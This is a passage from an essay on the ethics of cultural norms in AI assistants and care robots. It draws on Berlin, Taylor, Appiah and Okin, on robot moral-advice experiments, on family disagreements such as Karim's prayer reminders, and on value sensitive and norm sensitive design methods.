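Critics doubt that Berlin's position is stable. Prospect's *Good-bye to Berlin* remarks that value pluralism "can look dangerously like relativism". The weak point is his appeal to understanding. Berlin said that he could understand how people came to hold Nazi values, but also that others had to fight them, by war if necessary. Being able to understand a value is therefore not enough reason to respect it. He needs a further limit, and *Two Concepts of Liberty* offers "frontiers of freedom" that nobody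 may cross, which rule out torture and punishment without trial. Berlin based these limits partly on rules that people have accepted so long and so widely that they belong to our idea of a normal human being. A relativist might say much the same, at least about one society. The limits also give little guidance on everyday customs, such as those around invitations and tea.

### The lost good

Pluralism supports a direct objection to Mrs Yamada's robot:

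1. It is a genuine good to receive attention without having to ask for it.
2. A way of life that ranks this above quick relief is not mistaken.
3. The robot takes this good away from residents who rank it that way.
4. So the robot costs them something real, even though they get relief sooner.

A monist would dispute premise 1 by saying that people valued unasked attention only because it used to bring relief. Whether premise 3 is true depends on the home. If the robot saves nurses time and they spend it with residents, Mrs Yamada may get more unasked attention than before.

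The conclusion is also modest, since it identifies only a loss, and pluralists themselves hold that some losses are unavoidable. A home with one nurse on duty at night may be right to insist on plain requests, but it would still have a reason to make up for the loss, for example by having the nurse look in on Mrs Yamada without being called.

### Misrecognition

The philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), argued that people work out who they are in dialogue with others, so a demeaning picture of them can do real damage. One of his examples comes from feminists who argued that women had absorbed a picture of their own inferiority, and that some could not use new opportunities even after the obstacles fell away. Applied to an assistant, the argument is:

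1. People form their sense of who they are partly from how others see them.
2. A demeaning picture harms them if they come to accept it.
3. An assistant that keeps correcting a user's manners presents such a picture.
4. So the assistant can harm the user even if every correction makes life with other people easier.

Premise 3 is the doubtful one. Taylor was thinking of parents, lovers and whole societies, not writing tools. But someone who gets 40 corrections a day might well take them as society's judgment. One TwIPS user's complaint about the automatic checks is evidence of stress, but not of lower self-esteem. Taylor left open whether people had exaggerated this kind of harm.

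Having the assistant recognise the user's culture, the obvious remedy, can also go wrong, for reasons the philosopher K. Anthony Appiah gives in *Identity, Authenticity, Survival*, his reply to Taylor. He argues that large group identities come with scripts that people use to plan their lives and tell their life stories. Appiah, who describes himself as black and gay, says that demanding respect for people as black or as gay brings expectations about the proper way to be either, and he asks whether one kind of tyranny has replaced another. He would like his skin and sexuality to be personal matters, by which he means "not too tightly scripted".

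Appiah's scripts cover a whole life, but his worry also applies to greetings. A robot that greets every Indian resident with a namaste recognises their group but may not recognise them as individuals. Taylor adopted the 18th-century philosopher Herder's idea that individuals and peoples each have their own way of being. Appiah objects that being true to oneself and being true to one's people can require different things.

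### False neutrality

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the political theorist Iris Marion Young used the term "cultural imperialism" for a situation in which a dominant group's experience and culture become the norm for everyone, so that other people seem deviant. Taylor reports a similar charge against political principles that are supposed to treat everyone alike. If the principles really reflect one culture, only the others have to change to fit them. For an assistant, the argument is:

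1. The assistant's default manners come from one group.
2. The product presents them as "clear", "polite" or "professional", not as that group's manners.
3. Members of the group can use the assistant as they are, while others have to adapt and seem deficient until they do.
4. So the assistant treats its users unfairly, even if they all end up with good results.

This objection is about who had to adapt, so good results don't answer it. But the evidence for premise 1 is mixed. The models Cheng and colleagues tested followed Western norms better than Chinese and South Korean ones, but the reward models in *CRISP* scored vague tact above a German custom.

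In a footnote, Taylor mentions the similar case of Solzhenitsyn and other Russians, who argued that Soviet communism was alien to Russia too, so its mould belonged to no group. If a model's politeness also belongs to no group, premise 1 is false and the charge of favouring one group fails. Everyone would still have to fit the mould, which Taylor thinks would be bad enough.

### Dependence

Mrs Yamada's satisfaction may not settle the matter. Berlin observed that governments have seldom found it hard to make their subjects want what the government wants, and that people can sincerely call themselves free when they are not. Philosophers speak of adapted preferences when people adjust their wishes to what they can get. Her contentment could be an example:

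1. A user's satisfaction justifies a script only if she can still refuse it.
2. Long use of one script can destroy her power to refuse it, because she gets out of practice and other people stop responding to anything else.
3. So her satisfaction after long use may not justify the script.

There is little evidence for premise 2. The experiments on AI writing suggestions didn't test whether the effects last, and the autistic user who came to rely on ChatGPT for every email is a single case.

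We also can't dismiss a preference just because something outside the person shaped it. Appiah points out that people make themselves from a "tool kit of options" that their society provides, and that children don't begin with values of their own. If outside influence made a preference suspect, Mrs Yamada's old liking for unasked attention would be as suspect as her new habit of asking. What matters is what she can do now. Berlin measured freedom by how many paths stay open and how important they are. The home could check whether a nurse would still come if Mrs Yamada said nothing but looked unwell.

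The argument about adapted preferences can also be abused. Berlin warned about revolutionaries who claimed to know what the "real selves" of their opponents wanted. A designer would be doing something similar by taking the robot away from a contented resident on the grounds that her contentment must be false. Worries about adapted preferences are a poor reason to overrule her, though they are a good reason to keep an alternative available.

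### Which replies work?

One reply is that shared conventions make cooperation easier. An agency nurse who works in a different home every night needs residents to ask for help in a way she understands. Where people have to understand each other, this benefit can outweigh the lost good, though it doesn't show that nothing was lost. The reply is much weaker when a resident deals only with the machine, because a robot can easily use different manners with each resident. Nor does the reply defeat the false-neutrality argument, because the choice of manners decides who has to change, whereas driving on either side of the road would suit everyone about equally well.

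Users may also want to learn the dominant script, as an autistic adult preparing for a job interview might, so teaching it isn't wrong in itself. The misrecognition argument is also largely answered when the user asked for the lessons and knows whose manners they are, since a correction from a teacher you chose needn't imply that you are inferior. But the applicant wants to learn the script because employers expect it, and employers don't have to learn his, so the objection about false neutrality still applies.

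People adapt to keyboards, maps and lifts without anyone wronging them. This is a good answer to the dependence argument if that argument treats every lost skill as a loss of freedom, since a driver who can no longer read a map can still ask the way. The answer is weaker for manners, because other people adapt too. If all the residents learn to ask plainly, the nurses may get out of practice at noticing, and Mrs Yamada can't reverse that by herself. The comparison also doesn't answer the misrecognition argument, because a keyboard doesn't comment on the person using it.

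Cultures have also always changed through contact, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks a culture has a right to stay as it is. Taylor comes close to that view when he defends policies meant to ensure that future generations in Quebec keep identifying as French speakers. Appiah doubts that one generation can impose its way of life on its descendants and still respect their autonomy. If Navid's cousins decide that ritual refusals are tiresome, their great-aunt may be sad, but nobody has wronged her.

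However, conquest is also a form of contact, so the fact that cultures change doesn't make every change innocent. Someone who keeps pressing tab to accept a suggestion has hardly decided to give up a custom. The reply therefore doesn't defeat the dependence argument, which is about how the change happens. It also doesn't answer the false neutrality objection, the only one that none of the four replies defeats wherever its first premise is true.

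### Good help by whose standard?

So far, "the help works" has meant that Mrs Yamada gets relief sooner and is satisfied. Other ethical traditions would judge the robot differently.

In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) used the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care to review 18 studies of humanoid robots in care homes. Tronto says good care requires attentiveness to what people need, responsibility for meeting the need, competence, and responsiveness, which means finding out how the person experienced the care. Mrs Yamada's robot may be competent, but it is not attentive, because it leaves her to identify every need herself. Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues conclude that real robots can't match human carers' attentiveness either.

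Wynsberghe, who built a design method on Tronto's framework, regards its values as universal. This raises the question of whose values they were originally. Responsiveness is a partial safeguard, because a carer who takes it seriously has to find out whether this resident wanted this kind of attention.

In Confucian role ethics, people become good by living up to their roles in particular relationships, such as child, parent, teacher or friend, whereas some of Aristotle's virtues could in principle be cultivated alone. By the Confucian standard, a robot that reads to an old man every evening might help him less than one that reminds his grandson to visit.

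Ubuntu, an ethical tradition from southern Africa, holds that a person becomes a person through other people. A companion system that kept a resident happy but alone would do badly by that standard, however highly she rated it. *Unsocial Robots* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. But a designer can't learn from Confucianism or Ubuntu what a particular Chinese or South African user wants, and a "Confucian setting" for everyone in China would again use nationality as a proxy for what each person wants.

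The philosopher Charles Ess has proposed an ethical pluralism in which cultures can share a norm, such as privacy, but interpret and apply it differently. He looks for more agreement than Berlin expected. A robot could similarly show respect to Mrs Smith by asking her a plain question and to Mrs Yamada by noticing what she needs. Designers could then keep the same aim for every user and vary the robot's manners. This works only if people share the norm, and with a word as broad as "respect" they may agree on little more than the word. It also doesn't help if people agree on what two values mean but rank them differently, which is the kind of conflict that concerned Berlin.

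### Three kinds of moral advice from a robot

In *Robots as Moral Advisors* (2021), Kim, Wen and colleagues tested what happens when a robot gives advice based on different ethical traditions to people who have a chance to cheat. Each participant, an online worker in the US, rolled a virtual die out of the researchers' sight and was asked to report the first number. Numbers from one to five earned a bonus that rose from 10 to 90 cents, and a six earned nothing. In a video, a Nao robot explained the task and warned everyone that cheating would leave less money for the next participant.

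The researchers then randomly assigned people to hear one of three pieces of advice or none:

- **Rule** (deontology, the ethics of duties and principles): cheating to get a bigger bonus is morally wrong.
- **Identity** (virtue ethics): cheating "will make you a cheater".
- **Role** (Confucian role ethics): a good member of the community of online workers would not cheat at the others' expense.

In earlier studies with human advisers, appeals to identity had worked better than rules, and Kim and colleagues expected the same from the robot. They analysed the reports of 199 people, after excluding 41 for technical problems or for claiming a bonus that didn't match their number. If everyone had reported honestly, about 17% of each group would have claimed a five and about 17% a six.

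| Advice | People | Claimed a five (90 cents) | Claimed a six (nothing) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51 | 35% | 10% |
| Rule | 53 | 38% | 6% |
| Identity | 48 | 48% | 4% |
| Role | 47 | 43% | 4% |

All four groups claimed far more fives than chance would produce. If the extra fives came from people who had thrown something else, about 22% of those people lied in the group with no advice and about 38% in the identity group. But none of the groups given advice differed significantly from the group with no advice, so the increase could be due to chance. The groups were also so small that if advice had cut the share claiming a five from 35% to 20%, the experiment would have detected it only about 40% of the time.

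Kim and colleagues see preliminary evidence that rule-based advice works relatively well. That reading is generous, since people who heard the rule claimed slightly more fives than people who heard no advice. The researchers also treat the role group's numbers as significantly different from a fair die's, although p = .06 misses the usual 5% threshold.

The experiment was a weak test of Confucian ethics in particular. Confucian roles bind people to someone specific, such as a parent or teacher, but online workers are mostly strangers to each other. The group with no advice had also already heard that cheating would hurt the next person, which was much of the content of the role advice.

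The experiment also did not compare countries. Kim and colleagues measured individual values with a 16-question scale. They expected role advice to work better on collectivistic people but found no significant relationship. People who valued winning and status claimed somewhat larger bonuses (r = .17), but those values explain only about 3% of the variation in claims.

Larger bonuses are only indirect evidence of lying, and a brief video is a poor substitute for a robot in the room. But the main result has held up. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2024) report three studies in which none of the robot's advice reduced cheating, even when the researchers introduced the robot as having moral capacities. People who credited it with more moral capacity were more likely to cheat. The researchers suspect this was due to reactance, the urge to resist pressure, although people who meant to cheat may have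 seen the robot differently for other reasons.

Role-based advice worked better than rule-based advice when a robot asked students to be generous. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, had 61 students at an American university earn nine lottery tickets each by typing in invoices. A Pepper robot then asked them to donate tickets to a fund for fellow students in need. It appealed either to the principle of helping people in need or to their role as students and friends. The median donation was seven tickets after the appeal to their role and four after the appeal to the principle.

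The difference is only just significant (p = .048), and only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give a p value of about .10. The study also had no group without advice, so the role advice may have raised donations or the rule may have lowered them. The students who felt closest to their fellow students gave least after hearing the rule, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

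If the effect is real, a Confucian appeal influenced American students, so an ethical tradition can affect people far from where it began. It doesn't follow that the students were better off. Each ticket was a chance to win a $50 gift card, and the robot's success was judged by how many tickets they gave away.

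## Whose norms count when user, family and community disagree?

Confucian role ethics and Ubuntu judge care by a person's relationships, which gives a robot little guidance when the people in those relationships disagree. Suppose Karim, a 78-year-old widower, lives alone in Birmingham with a care robot that his daughter Leila chose and pays for. Leila is a practising Muslim and thinks her father is too. She asks the robot to remind him of the five daily prayers and to warn him when food isn't halal. But Karim stopped praying after his wife died, and he eats whatever his neighbour cooks. He hasn't told Leila because it would upset her.

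An instruction to "respect the user's culture" isn't enough to determine what the robot should do. Leila can say she is protecting her father's culture from a machine that would otherwise follow English habits, but Karim can say he belongs to that culture as much as she does and has made up his own mind about prayer.

The robot also can't tell whether he has dropped the prayers or forgotten them. A reminder would help if he forgot, but it would pester him if he has lapsed. Leila's request doesn't settle the question, since she doesn't know either. If he has dropped them, the robot could easily reveal this to Leila by telling her that he declined the reminders, or by keeping a log of ignored ones that she can read.

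### Minorities within minorities

Karim is a minority of one within his family, and political philosophers have argued about a similar problem in the law. Some minority groups claim special rights, such as exemptions from certain laws or control over their own affairs. These rights protect the group from the majority, but they can also give the group's powerful members more power over its women, children and religious dissenters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "minorities within minorities" as one name for this problem.

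Will Kymlicka, a leading defender of such rights, bases them on the interests of individuals, who need a secure culture to respect themselves and to have meaningful choices. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, started from the same interests and reached a less welcoming conclusion:

1. Liberals should support cultural rights only if these help members to respect themselves and choose how to live.
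2. A person's place within the culture matters at least as much for this as the culture's survival.
3. Most cultures give women a lower place, and families enforce it largely at home, where courts seldom see it.
4. So a right that helps a culture survive may harm the women in it.

Okin cites Laurie Olsen's study of immigrants at a Californian high school. The young men tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while the young women felt they had to steer between them, which was very hard on them, because their families expected them to carry on the original culture. In *Susan Okin Responds*, her reply to critics, Okin calls for separate discussions with the women of any group whose spokesmen claim rights. She especially wants to hear from young women, since older women often enforce the rules they grew up with.

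Premise 3 matters most for care robots, because they work inside the home. Karim's case doesn't fit Okin's usual pattern, since he is a man and the older of the two. But he depends on Leila, and that gives her power over him. In *Culture Constrains*, Halley thinks Okin's focus on women is too narrow, because parents constrain all their children just by raising them in a culture. When a parent becomes frail, the child can constrain the parent instead.

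In his reply to Okin, Kymlicka supports external protections, which a group claims against outsiders, but rejects internal restrictions, which it claims against its own members. By this test, a care home should provide halal meals for residents who want them, but a robot shouldn't press Karim to eat them.

Critics reply that the same measure can both protect and restrict people. Suppose a care home lets families fill in a religious profile so that the kitchen doesn't serve everyone English food by default. The profile protects devout residents who can't speak up for themselves, but it also lets Leila decide what her father eats. Halley adds that Kymlicka relies too much on intentions, since a policy can predictably restrict people without anyone meaning it to. Leila doesn't mean to control her father, but the reminders would still have that effect.

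Spinner-Halev finds the feminist argument most persuasive against arrangements that give a group formal legal power over its members. A reminder on a robot is much weaker than legal power. But Okin argued that families can control people without any legal power, so the argument is still somewhat persuasive here.

In *Varied Moral World*, Parekh agrees with Okin that culture can't excuse oppression, but he would demand respect for certain basic rights and "go no further". He thinks outsiders are bad at judging how unequal a culture is, beyond clear cases of harm. He also calls it patronising to assume that women who reject the feminist view must be victims of indoctrination. He says some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated.

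Karim might likewise accept the reminders because he wants to please Leila, and a designer shouldn't assume that she has bullied him into it. Okin would want someone to ask him about it when Leila isn't there. Parekh's argument gives no reason not to do this, because he also warns against accepting people's accounts of themselves uncritically.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension, but he is more willing to leave groups alone. By Okin's account, he judges a way of life by whether the people in it are prepared to acquiesce. She objects that people may acquiesce because they lack power or have learned to think little of themselves. The same objection would apply to a robot that treated Karim's silence as consent.

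Defenders of cultural rights often answer that members can leave their group. Kymlicka's *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism* describes a dispute over what the freedom to leave requires. For Kukathas, the legal freedom to go is enough. Raz also wants people to know their options and have the skills to succeed elsewhere, and Okin wants the state to remove sexist practices that make leaving hard. An off switch gives Karim only the kind of freedom Kukathas requires. The switch is of little use to him if it turns off his medicine reminders along with the prayer reminders, or if Leila gets a message when he presses it.

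### What older people and carers said

Researchers in ACCOMPANY, a European project on care robots, held 21 focus groups about family conflicts that participants might face. The 123 participants were from France, the Netherlands and the UK. Each group consisted of older people, informal carers such as relatives, or paid carers. The groups discussed four fictional people, each living alone with a robot.

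| Person | Conflict | How participants tended to respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marie, 78 | The robot urges her to walk because she has leg ulcers. She ignores it and tells the nurse she is moving more. | The robot may encourage her but not wear her down or refuse to bring drinks. |
| Frank, 89 | His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online fishing forum. He says he is too old for new friends. | Coax him to try it, then accept his answer. |
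| Nina, 70 | She has been rude since a stroke. The robot withholds help until she says "please" and "thank you". | The robot shouldn't try to change what she is like. |
| Louis, 75 | His daughters-in-law want an alert whenever he falls and a block on online poker. | The robot should call for help if he can't get up, even against his wishes. Limits on his stakes may be acceptable, but not to protect an inheritance. |

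Nina's robot comes closest to imposing a social script, and participants disliked it for much the same reason that Karim might dislike his reminders.

Participants usually looked for an agreement first. Older people talked about compromise, informal carers about persuasion, and paid carers about negotiation. If talking failed, most would let the older person decide unless serious harm was likely. Paid carers were less willing to give way, and one would have told Louis that he had to accept the alert or lose the support that kept him at home.

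Participants also reasoned from roles. One said that a robot offering poker would be like a nurse suggesting a game. Others assumed that the user had agreed to terms before the robot arrived and should keep to them. Such an agreement would help in Karim's case only if someone had asked him about prayer beforehand.

Many participants doubted that a robot could negotiate and wanted a person to do it. Their doubts date from before language models, and a current robot could argue with Karim for hours. They also worried that a tireless machine might wear people down until they comply, and this ability to argue makes that worry more serious.

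### Do these views hold elsewhere?

The researchers don't claim that their findings generalise. They worked in three neighbouring, wealthy countries and recruited partly from user panels set up for the robot project, whose members may be unusually open to robots. None of the scenarios involved religion or a dietary custom. Participants also judged invented people, and Leila might answer differently about her own father.

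The study's design may have favoured autonomy as well. The researchers had already argued that autonomy should override other values, and they wrote the scenarios around conflicts between six values they had chosen. They didn't show participants this framework, and they report that safety mattered more to participants than they had expected, so the results didn't just confirm their expectations. But they can't tell which values participants would have raised in response to other scenarios.

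Newer research supports putting autonomy first, but the answer depends on who is asked. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), care-home residents, relatives and staff all ranked residents' autonomy above care. Relatives and staff, but not residents, stressed that the robot should try to motivate a resident before accepting a refusal. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) cites research in which many older adults preferred systems that wait for the user to start an interaction. Caregivers in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) wanted control over the system because they felt ultimately responsible for the older person.

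So the finding that autonomy usually comes first is reasonable evidence about people like the participants, but weak evidence about a Muslim family in Birmingham and weaker still about families in Iran or Japan. To find out whether it holds more widely, researchers could describe Karim's case to older people and their adult children in several countries, interviewing them separately so that neither had to answer in front of the other.

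### Four rules for the robot

Designers still have to choose a rule for disagreements. Karim's prayers and Louis's falls show how four simple rules differ.

| Rule | Karim's prayers | Louis's falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the user | No reminders | No alert, even if he can't get up |
| Follow the household | Reminders | An alert after every fall |
| Follow the local majority | Depends on the neighbourhood | Probably an alert if he can't get up |
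| Follow the user within a floor of protections | Reminders only if he wants them | An alert if he can't get up, sent to someone he chooses |

Following the user's wishes works for Karim but could leave Louis on the floor for hours. In the scenario this had already happened once, and his daughters-in-law then had to look after him for days. The rule is even worse when the user wants power over someone else. A devout grandfather could ask the robot to report what his granddaughter wears when she visits, and the robot would then be helping with the kind of control Okin describes. ACCOMPANY didn't study homes with several users, where such conflicts would be common.

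Some users also like the idea of an assistant that follows the household's wishes. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, a 69-year-old man with memory problems imagined his family first working out what they wanted and then giving the robot "a more coherent and unified set of instructions". That is fine if he has a real say. But a family can also look united because its weakest member has stopped objecting, and in practice the person who speaks for the household may be whoever set up the account, who in Karim's case is Leila.

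The household has some claims of its own. If Karim moved in with Leila, she could reasonably ask him to keep pork out of her pans. The robot could remind him of that house rule without commenting on what he eats in a café.

Under the majority rule, the robot would remind Karim to pray if he lived on a mostly Muslim street. If he moved a mile away, it might stop, and it would also ignore a devout neighbour who wanted reminders. The majority's habits are a reasonable guide to how loudly a robot should talk in a shared corridor, but not to whether one man wants to pray, which most people in the area may well consider none of their business.

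The fourth rule lets the user decide, except for a few protections that neither the user nor the family can switch off. Parekh's basic rights work in a similar way. For a care robot, the protections might include calling for help in an emergency, never withholding food or help to enforce manners, keeping the user's beliefs private from relatives, and refusing to police another adult.

This rule also has faults. Somebody has to write the list, and every addition gives the designer's norms more power. Parekh worries that broad definitions of equality invite "missionary zeal", and broad definitions of safety could do the same. A robot that treated poker or bacon as a danger would leave its user little to decide. But a short list misses the quiet family pressure that concerned Okin. Louis could also fairly complain that the alert overrides his choices about his own body.

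I would still expect it to do the least damage of the four in these cases.

Under this rule, the robot would tell Leila that it sets up personal reminders only if the user agrees. It would give every relative the same reply about any personal reminder, so the reply would reveal nothing about Karim. It would then ask him in private whether he wants reminders to pray, without suggesting that he should. If he says no, it would drop the subject and keep no record that Leila can see.

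The robot shouldn't lie for Karim either. One participant quoted in *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* wanted agents to tell others "that I'm a happy person", and Karim might like the robot to tell Leila that he still prays. If the robot keeps quiet, it protects him without deceiving her. Leila can still ask him herself, which is how most of the focus groups wanted people to settle such things.

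### When the user can't decide

All this assumes that Karim can make the decision himself. If he develops dementia, someone may have to make it for him, and his years of prayer and his later lapse would support different choices.

In a 2017 case, an English court decided whether IH, a 39-year-old Muslim man with learning difficulties, should fast during Ramadan and whether carers should remove his body hair, a custom familiar to many Muslims. IH couldn't make these decisions himself. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the court found that he was under no religious obligation to do either, because he was not "legally competent". It decided that neither was in his best interests. His family already agreed that he needn't fast.

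A robot that looked up "Muslim" and found "fasts during Ramadan" would have missed Islam's own exception to fasting. Bevan Brittan's *IH (Observance of Muslim Practice)* advises decision-makers to check for such exceptions and to distinguish the family's wishes from the person's.

No5's *Re IH* (2017) reports that the judge also said a decision about someone's best interests should contain "a strong element of 'substituted judgment'", which means trying to decide as the person would have done. This is harder with Karim because he has held two views. His later view deserves more weight if he reached it while he could still think it through, but if he has told nobody, the people deciding for him won't know about it. A private record of his wishes, opened only if he loses the ability to decide, would help.

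Even then, the robot needn't correct every departure from his old habits. In *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), caregivers often chose not to correct a disoriented person. One participant said a robot should know whether the person "likes being told or asked".

### Is putting the individual first just another culture's norm?

The fourth rule gives Karim the final say over his own prayers. Critics can object that this is a liberal, largely Western norm, and that many families decide such matters together. Parekh calls liberalism "but one valuable culture among many". Peetush (2003), in *Kymlicka, Multiculturalism, and Non-Western Nations*, sees serious problems in Kymlicka's account of the relationship between Western and non-Western nations. A value pluralist would add that family loyalty is also a good, so individual choice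 doesn't automatically outweigh it.

One answer is that liberalism is not such a "foreign" value for many post-colonial peoples, as even Okin's critic Bhabha points out in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*. Kymlicka writes that commitment to individual autonomy crosses ethnic, linguistic and religious lines in modern societies, and that immigrants quickly absorb basic liberal-democratic principles. But his evidence comes mainly from Western democracies, and someone can support free elections while thinking that a daughter should manage her father's religious life.

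A better answer is that the rule settles who decides, not what Karim should value. He can put his family first by asking the robot to follow Leila's instructions, and he can change his mind later. Under the household rule, someone who disagrees can't opt out. The claim that "in his culture, the family decides" can't justify the household rule either, because Karim belongs to that culture and his disagreement is part of the evidence about what that culture holds.

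This answer doesn't make the rule neutral. A man who expects his children to arrange things for him may find a private question embarrassing, or take it as an invitation to go behind his daughter's back. Asking him in front of Leila would avoid that but make it hard for him to say no. The case for asking privately is that an unnecessary question would do less harm than unwanted reminders. The question would cause a moment's awkwardness, and he could answer it by leaving the decision to Leila, whereas the reminders would come five times a day, and to stop them he might have to tell her what he has been hiding.

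## Which design methods let users shape the script?

Karim's robot can ask him in private about prayer reminders only if a designer thought of the question before he started using it. Some methods involve future users at that design stage. Others train a language model to handle more than one view, or let people correct a product once they have it. These methods give users very different amounts of power. For example, a resident who joins a focus group may help change a robot's design for everybody but be unable to adjust the one in her own corridor.

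### From a value to a knock on the door

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman introduced in the 1990s, is the best-known method that designers use before a product is released. They list the people who will use the product and those it will affect indirectly, find out what these people consider important in life, look for conflicts, and turn the results into requirements. An early project applied the method to informed consent for web browser cookies.

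The hardest step is turning a value into a technical requirement. In *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, Dignum, Dignum and colleagues recommend that roboticists use social norms as an intermediate step. Roboticists would first identify the values a robot should uphold, then the norms that hold where it will work, and then decide how to link both to technical requirements. For example, the value of privacy might lead to the norm that nobody enters a resident's room unannounced, and then to the requirement that the robot knock. If designers record these links, someone who dislikes the knocking can find out why the robot does it.

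*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* applies value sensitive design to a robot meant to fetch residents of a Swiss nursing home and walk them to therapy. The researchers recruited 23 people, including residents, relatives, carers and therapists. In interviews, they asked open questions about each of the robot's six tasks, then laid out cards naming 14 values and asked which three mattered most for each task. They also showed residents a real robot and discussed their reactions.

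This produced a list of 22 values, eight of which weren't on the cards. People mentioned competence most often, followed by one of the additions, individuality, which meant attention to a person's own needs and preferences. The details are more useful to a designer than the list. One resident was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. Both cared about privacy, so a designer who noted only "privacy" would have to guess which behaviour each wanted. Residents also wanted the robot to address people formally and overtake them on the left.

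The researchers suggest how the robot should handle some conflicts. If it notices that a resident feels unwell, it should ask her before telling the staff, which leaves the choice with her. If she refuses therapy, it should accept her answer but notify the staff so that they can step in. That may be sensible for a frail resident, but it means that a staff member may ask her again after she has said no to the robot. Only five of the 23 participants were residents. The researchers left the work of building these values into a robot for later, so the study shows that the method can produce specific requirements, but not that residents are better off with them.

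Consulting people also doesn't guarantee a good decision. Dignum and colleagues point out that participation can make a result socially accepted without making it morally acceptable. For example, a meeting of relatives and care staff might well vote to give Karim his prayer reminders.

### A ready-made list

Few robotics teams have time for 23 interviews. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) offer a quicker method, a web tool called the HRI Value Compass. They reviewed 43 papers on robots in healthcare, education and homes, discussed the results with European experts in ethics and philosophy, and identified eight values divided into 26 topics. A designer using the tool enters who will use the robot, where and why, and which social norms might matter there. The designer then answers questions on the topics, such as whether the robot increases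 the user's independence, and receives a summary of the answers.

Twenty HRI researchers, most of them students, tried the tool on two invented scenarios, which took 70 minutes on average. They agreed it made them think about parts of the scenarios they hadn't considered (4.10 out of 5) but were lukewarm about using it in future (2.90). Another 26 people were recruited but didn't finish, and they may have liked it less. Nobody did the exercise without the tool, so an hour of unaided thought might have worked as well.

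Researchers working in North America or Western Europe wrote all 43 papers, a gap that Abbo and colleagues acknowledge. The tool would prompt a designer in Jakarta to think about culture but provide little information about the local one. It also can't replace asking users, since it draws on published papers and experts.

### Should designers start from norms instead?

In *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?*, Martin, Clancy and colleagues (2023) argue that value-based methods carry Western assumptions. Friedman's standard list of values includes autonomy and informed consent. In China, they report, a patient's autonomy can extend to the family, so doctors are expected to seek the whole family's consent. A consent form with space for only one signature would not accommodate this practice.

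They also doubt that values predict behaviour. In a well-known experiment, theology students who were late to give a talk on the Good Samaritan failed to help a sick person on the way. They argue that norms predict behaviour better and are easier to measure because observers can see what people do. Comparing norms also shows differences between cultures that comparing values misses. Singapore and Brazil both count as collectivist, but Singapore has many strictly enforced norms and Brazil has fewer and looser ones.

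Norm sensitive design relies less on interviews. Designers take a prototype to where people will use it and watch how it changes their behaviour. Martin and colleagues add five questions for designers to ask, including when changing a society's norms would go too far.

The criticism of value lists is stronger than the case for replacing them with norms. The theology students presumably knew the norm of helping people in distress as well as the value, so the experiment counts against both. The paper's main example is a crowd crush that killed ten people at the Astroworld music festival in 2021. It cites physicists who found that people in a mosh pit, where dancers slam into each other, move much like molecules in a gas. But molecules have no expectations of each other, and by Bicchieri's definition, a movement that people make regardless of what they believe isn't a norm.

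Watching users isn't enough either, because an observer among Bicchieri's reluctant veil-wearers wouldn't see their reluctance. A designer has to ask the women in private what they want and what they think others expect.

Clancy and Zhu's earlier version of the argument, *From Value- to Norm-sensitive Design?*, presented the method as an alternative to value sensitive design. The later paper presents it as a complement and calls for research on whether it works. Treating it as a complement is easier to defend, since a designer needs to know both what people care about and what they expect of each other.

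### Coffee instead of water

Integrative social robotics, an approach proposed by the philosopher Johanna Seibt, goes further in changing who designs a robot. It has five principles:

1. The product is an interaction between people and a robot, not the robot itself.
2. Experts from every relevant discipline take part from beginning to end.
3. The team describes each interaction as each of the two parties experiences it and as society's norms define it.
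4. The team keeps adjusting the interaction to its setting, with feedback from the people there.
5. Values come before usefulness, and robots may do only what humans should do but can't.

The third principle suits Navid's dinner invitation well. He may say a plain "don't cook for me" to be considerate, his great-aunt may take it as a rejection, and the rules of taarof determine what a guest was supposed to say.

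In *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, Fischer, Seibt and colleagues applied a light version of the approach to a robot for a care centre in Køge, Denmark. The robot was meant to move laundry and rubbish, guide residents to meals, and bring them water to prevent dehydration, which had been an important problem in German care homes.

Before anyone applied the five principles, a researcher spent 24 hours observing the centre, and the team held interviews and focus groups. They found that none of the residents drank water. Carers knew what each person liked to drink, when, and from which cup. The team changed the job to serving coffee between meals, hoping residents would stay and talk in the common room instead of going back to their rooms. Ordinary observation and interviews were enough to show that an assumption from one country's care homes did not hold in another.

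The five principles were applied afterwards, when experts in fields such as philosophy, sociology and design commented on the plans. The designer noticed that the robot carried the drinks behind it, so it would turn its back on the people it was serving. The tray stayed at the back because a tray at the front would have blocked a laser scanner, and a second scanner cost about €5,000.

That decision looks odd given the project's own figures. The team estimated that three robots could save a home of about 50 residents roughly €135,000 a year. Three extra scanners would cost €15,000, about a ninth of one year's saving. The saving was hypothetical, and a higher price might still have put buyers off. But the example shows that a consultation can correctly identify a social problem without changing the product.

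The fifth principle, that the robot should do only what humans can't, had little force either. Carers can serve coffee, so the robot seems to break this rule. Fischer and colleagues reply that the rule might allow it if there weren't enough staff, and 73% of Danish municipalities reported a shortage. They say the wording is deliberately vague to provoke debate. But if "can't" includes "can't at the current budget", the rule excludes very little. The team also recognised a drawback for residents, since carers who no longer serve the drinks have fewer chances to chat and know less about how much each person has drunk.

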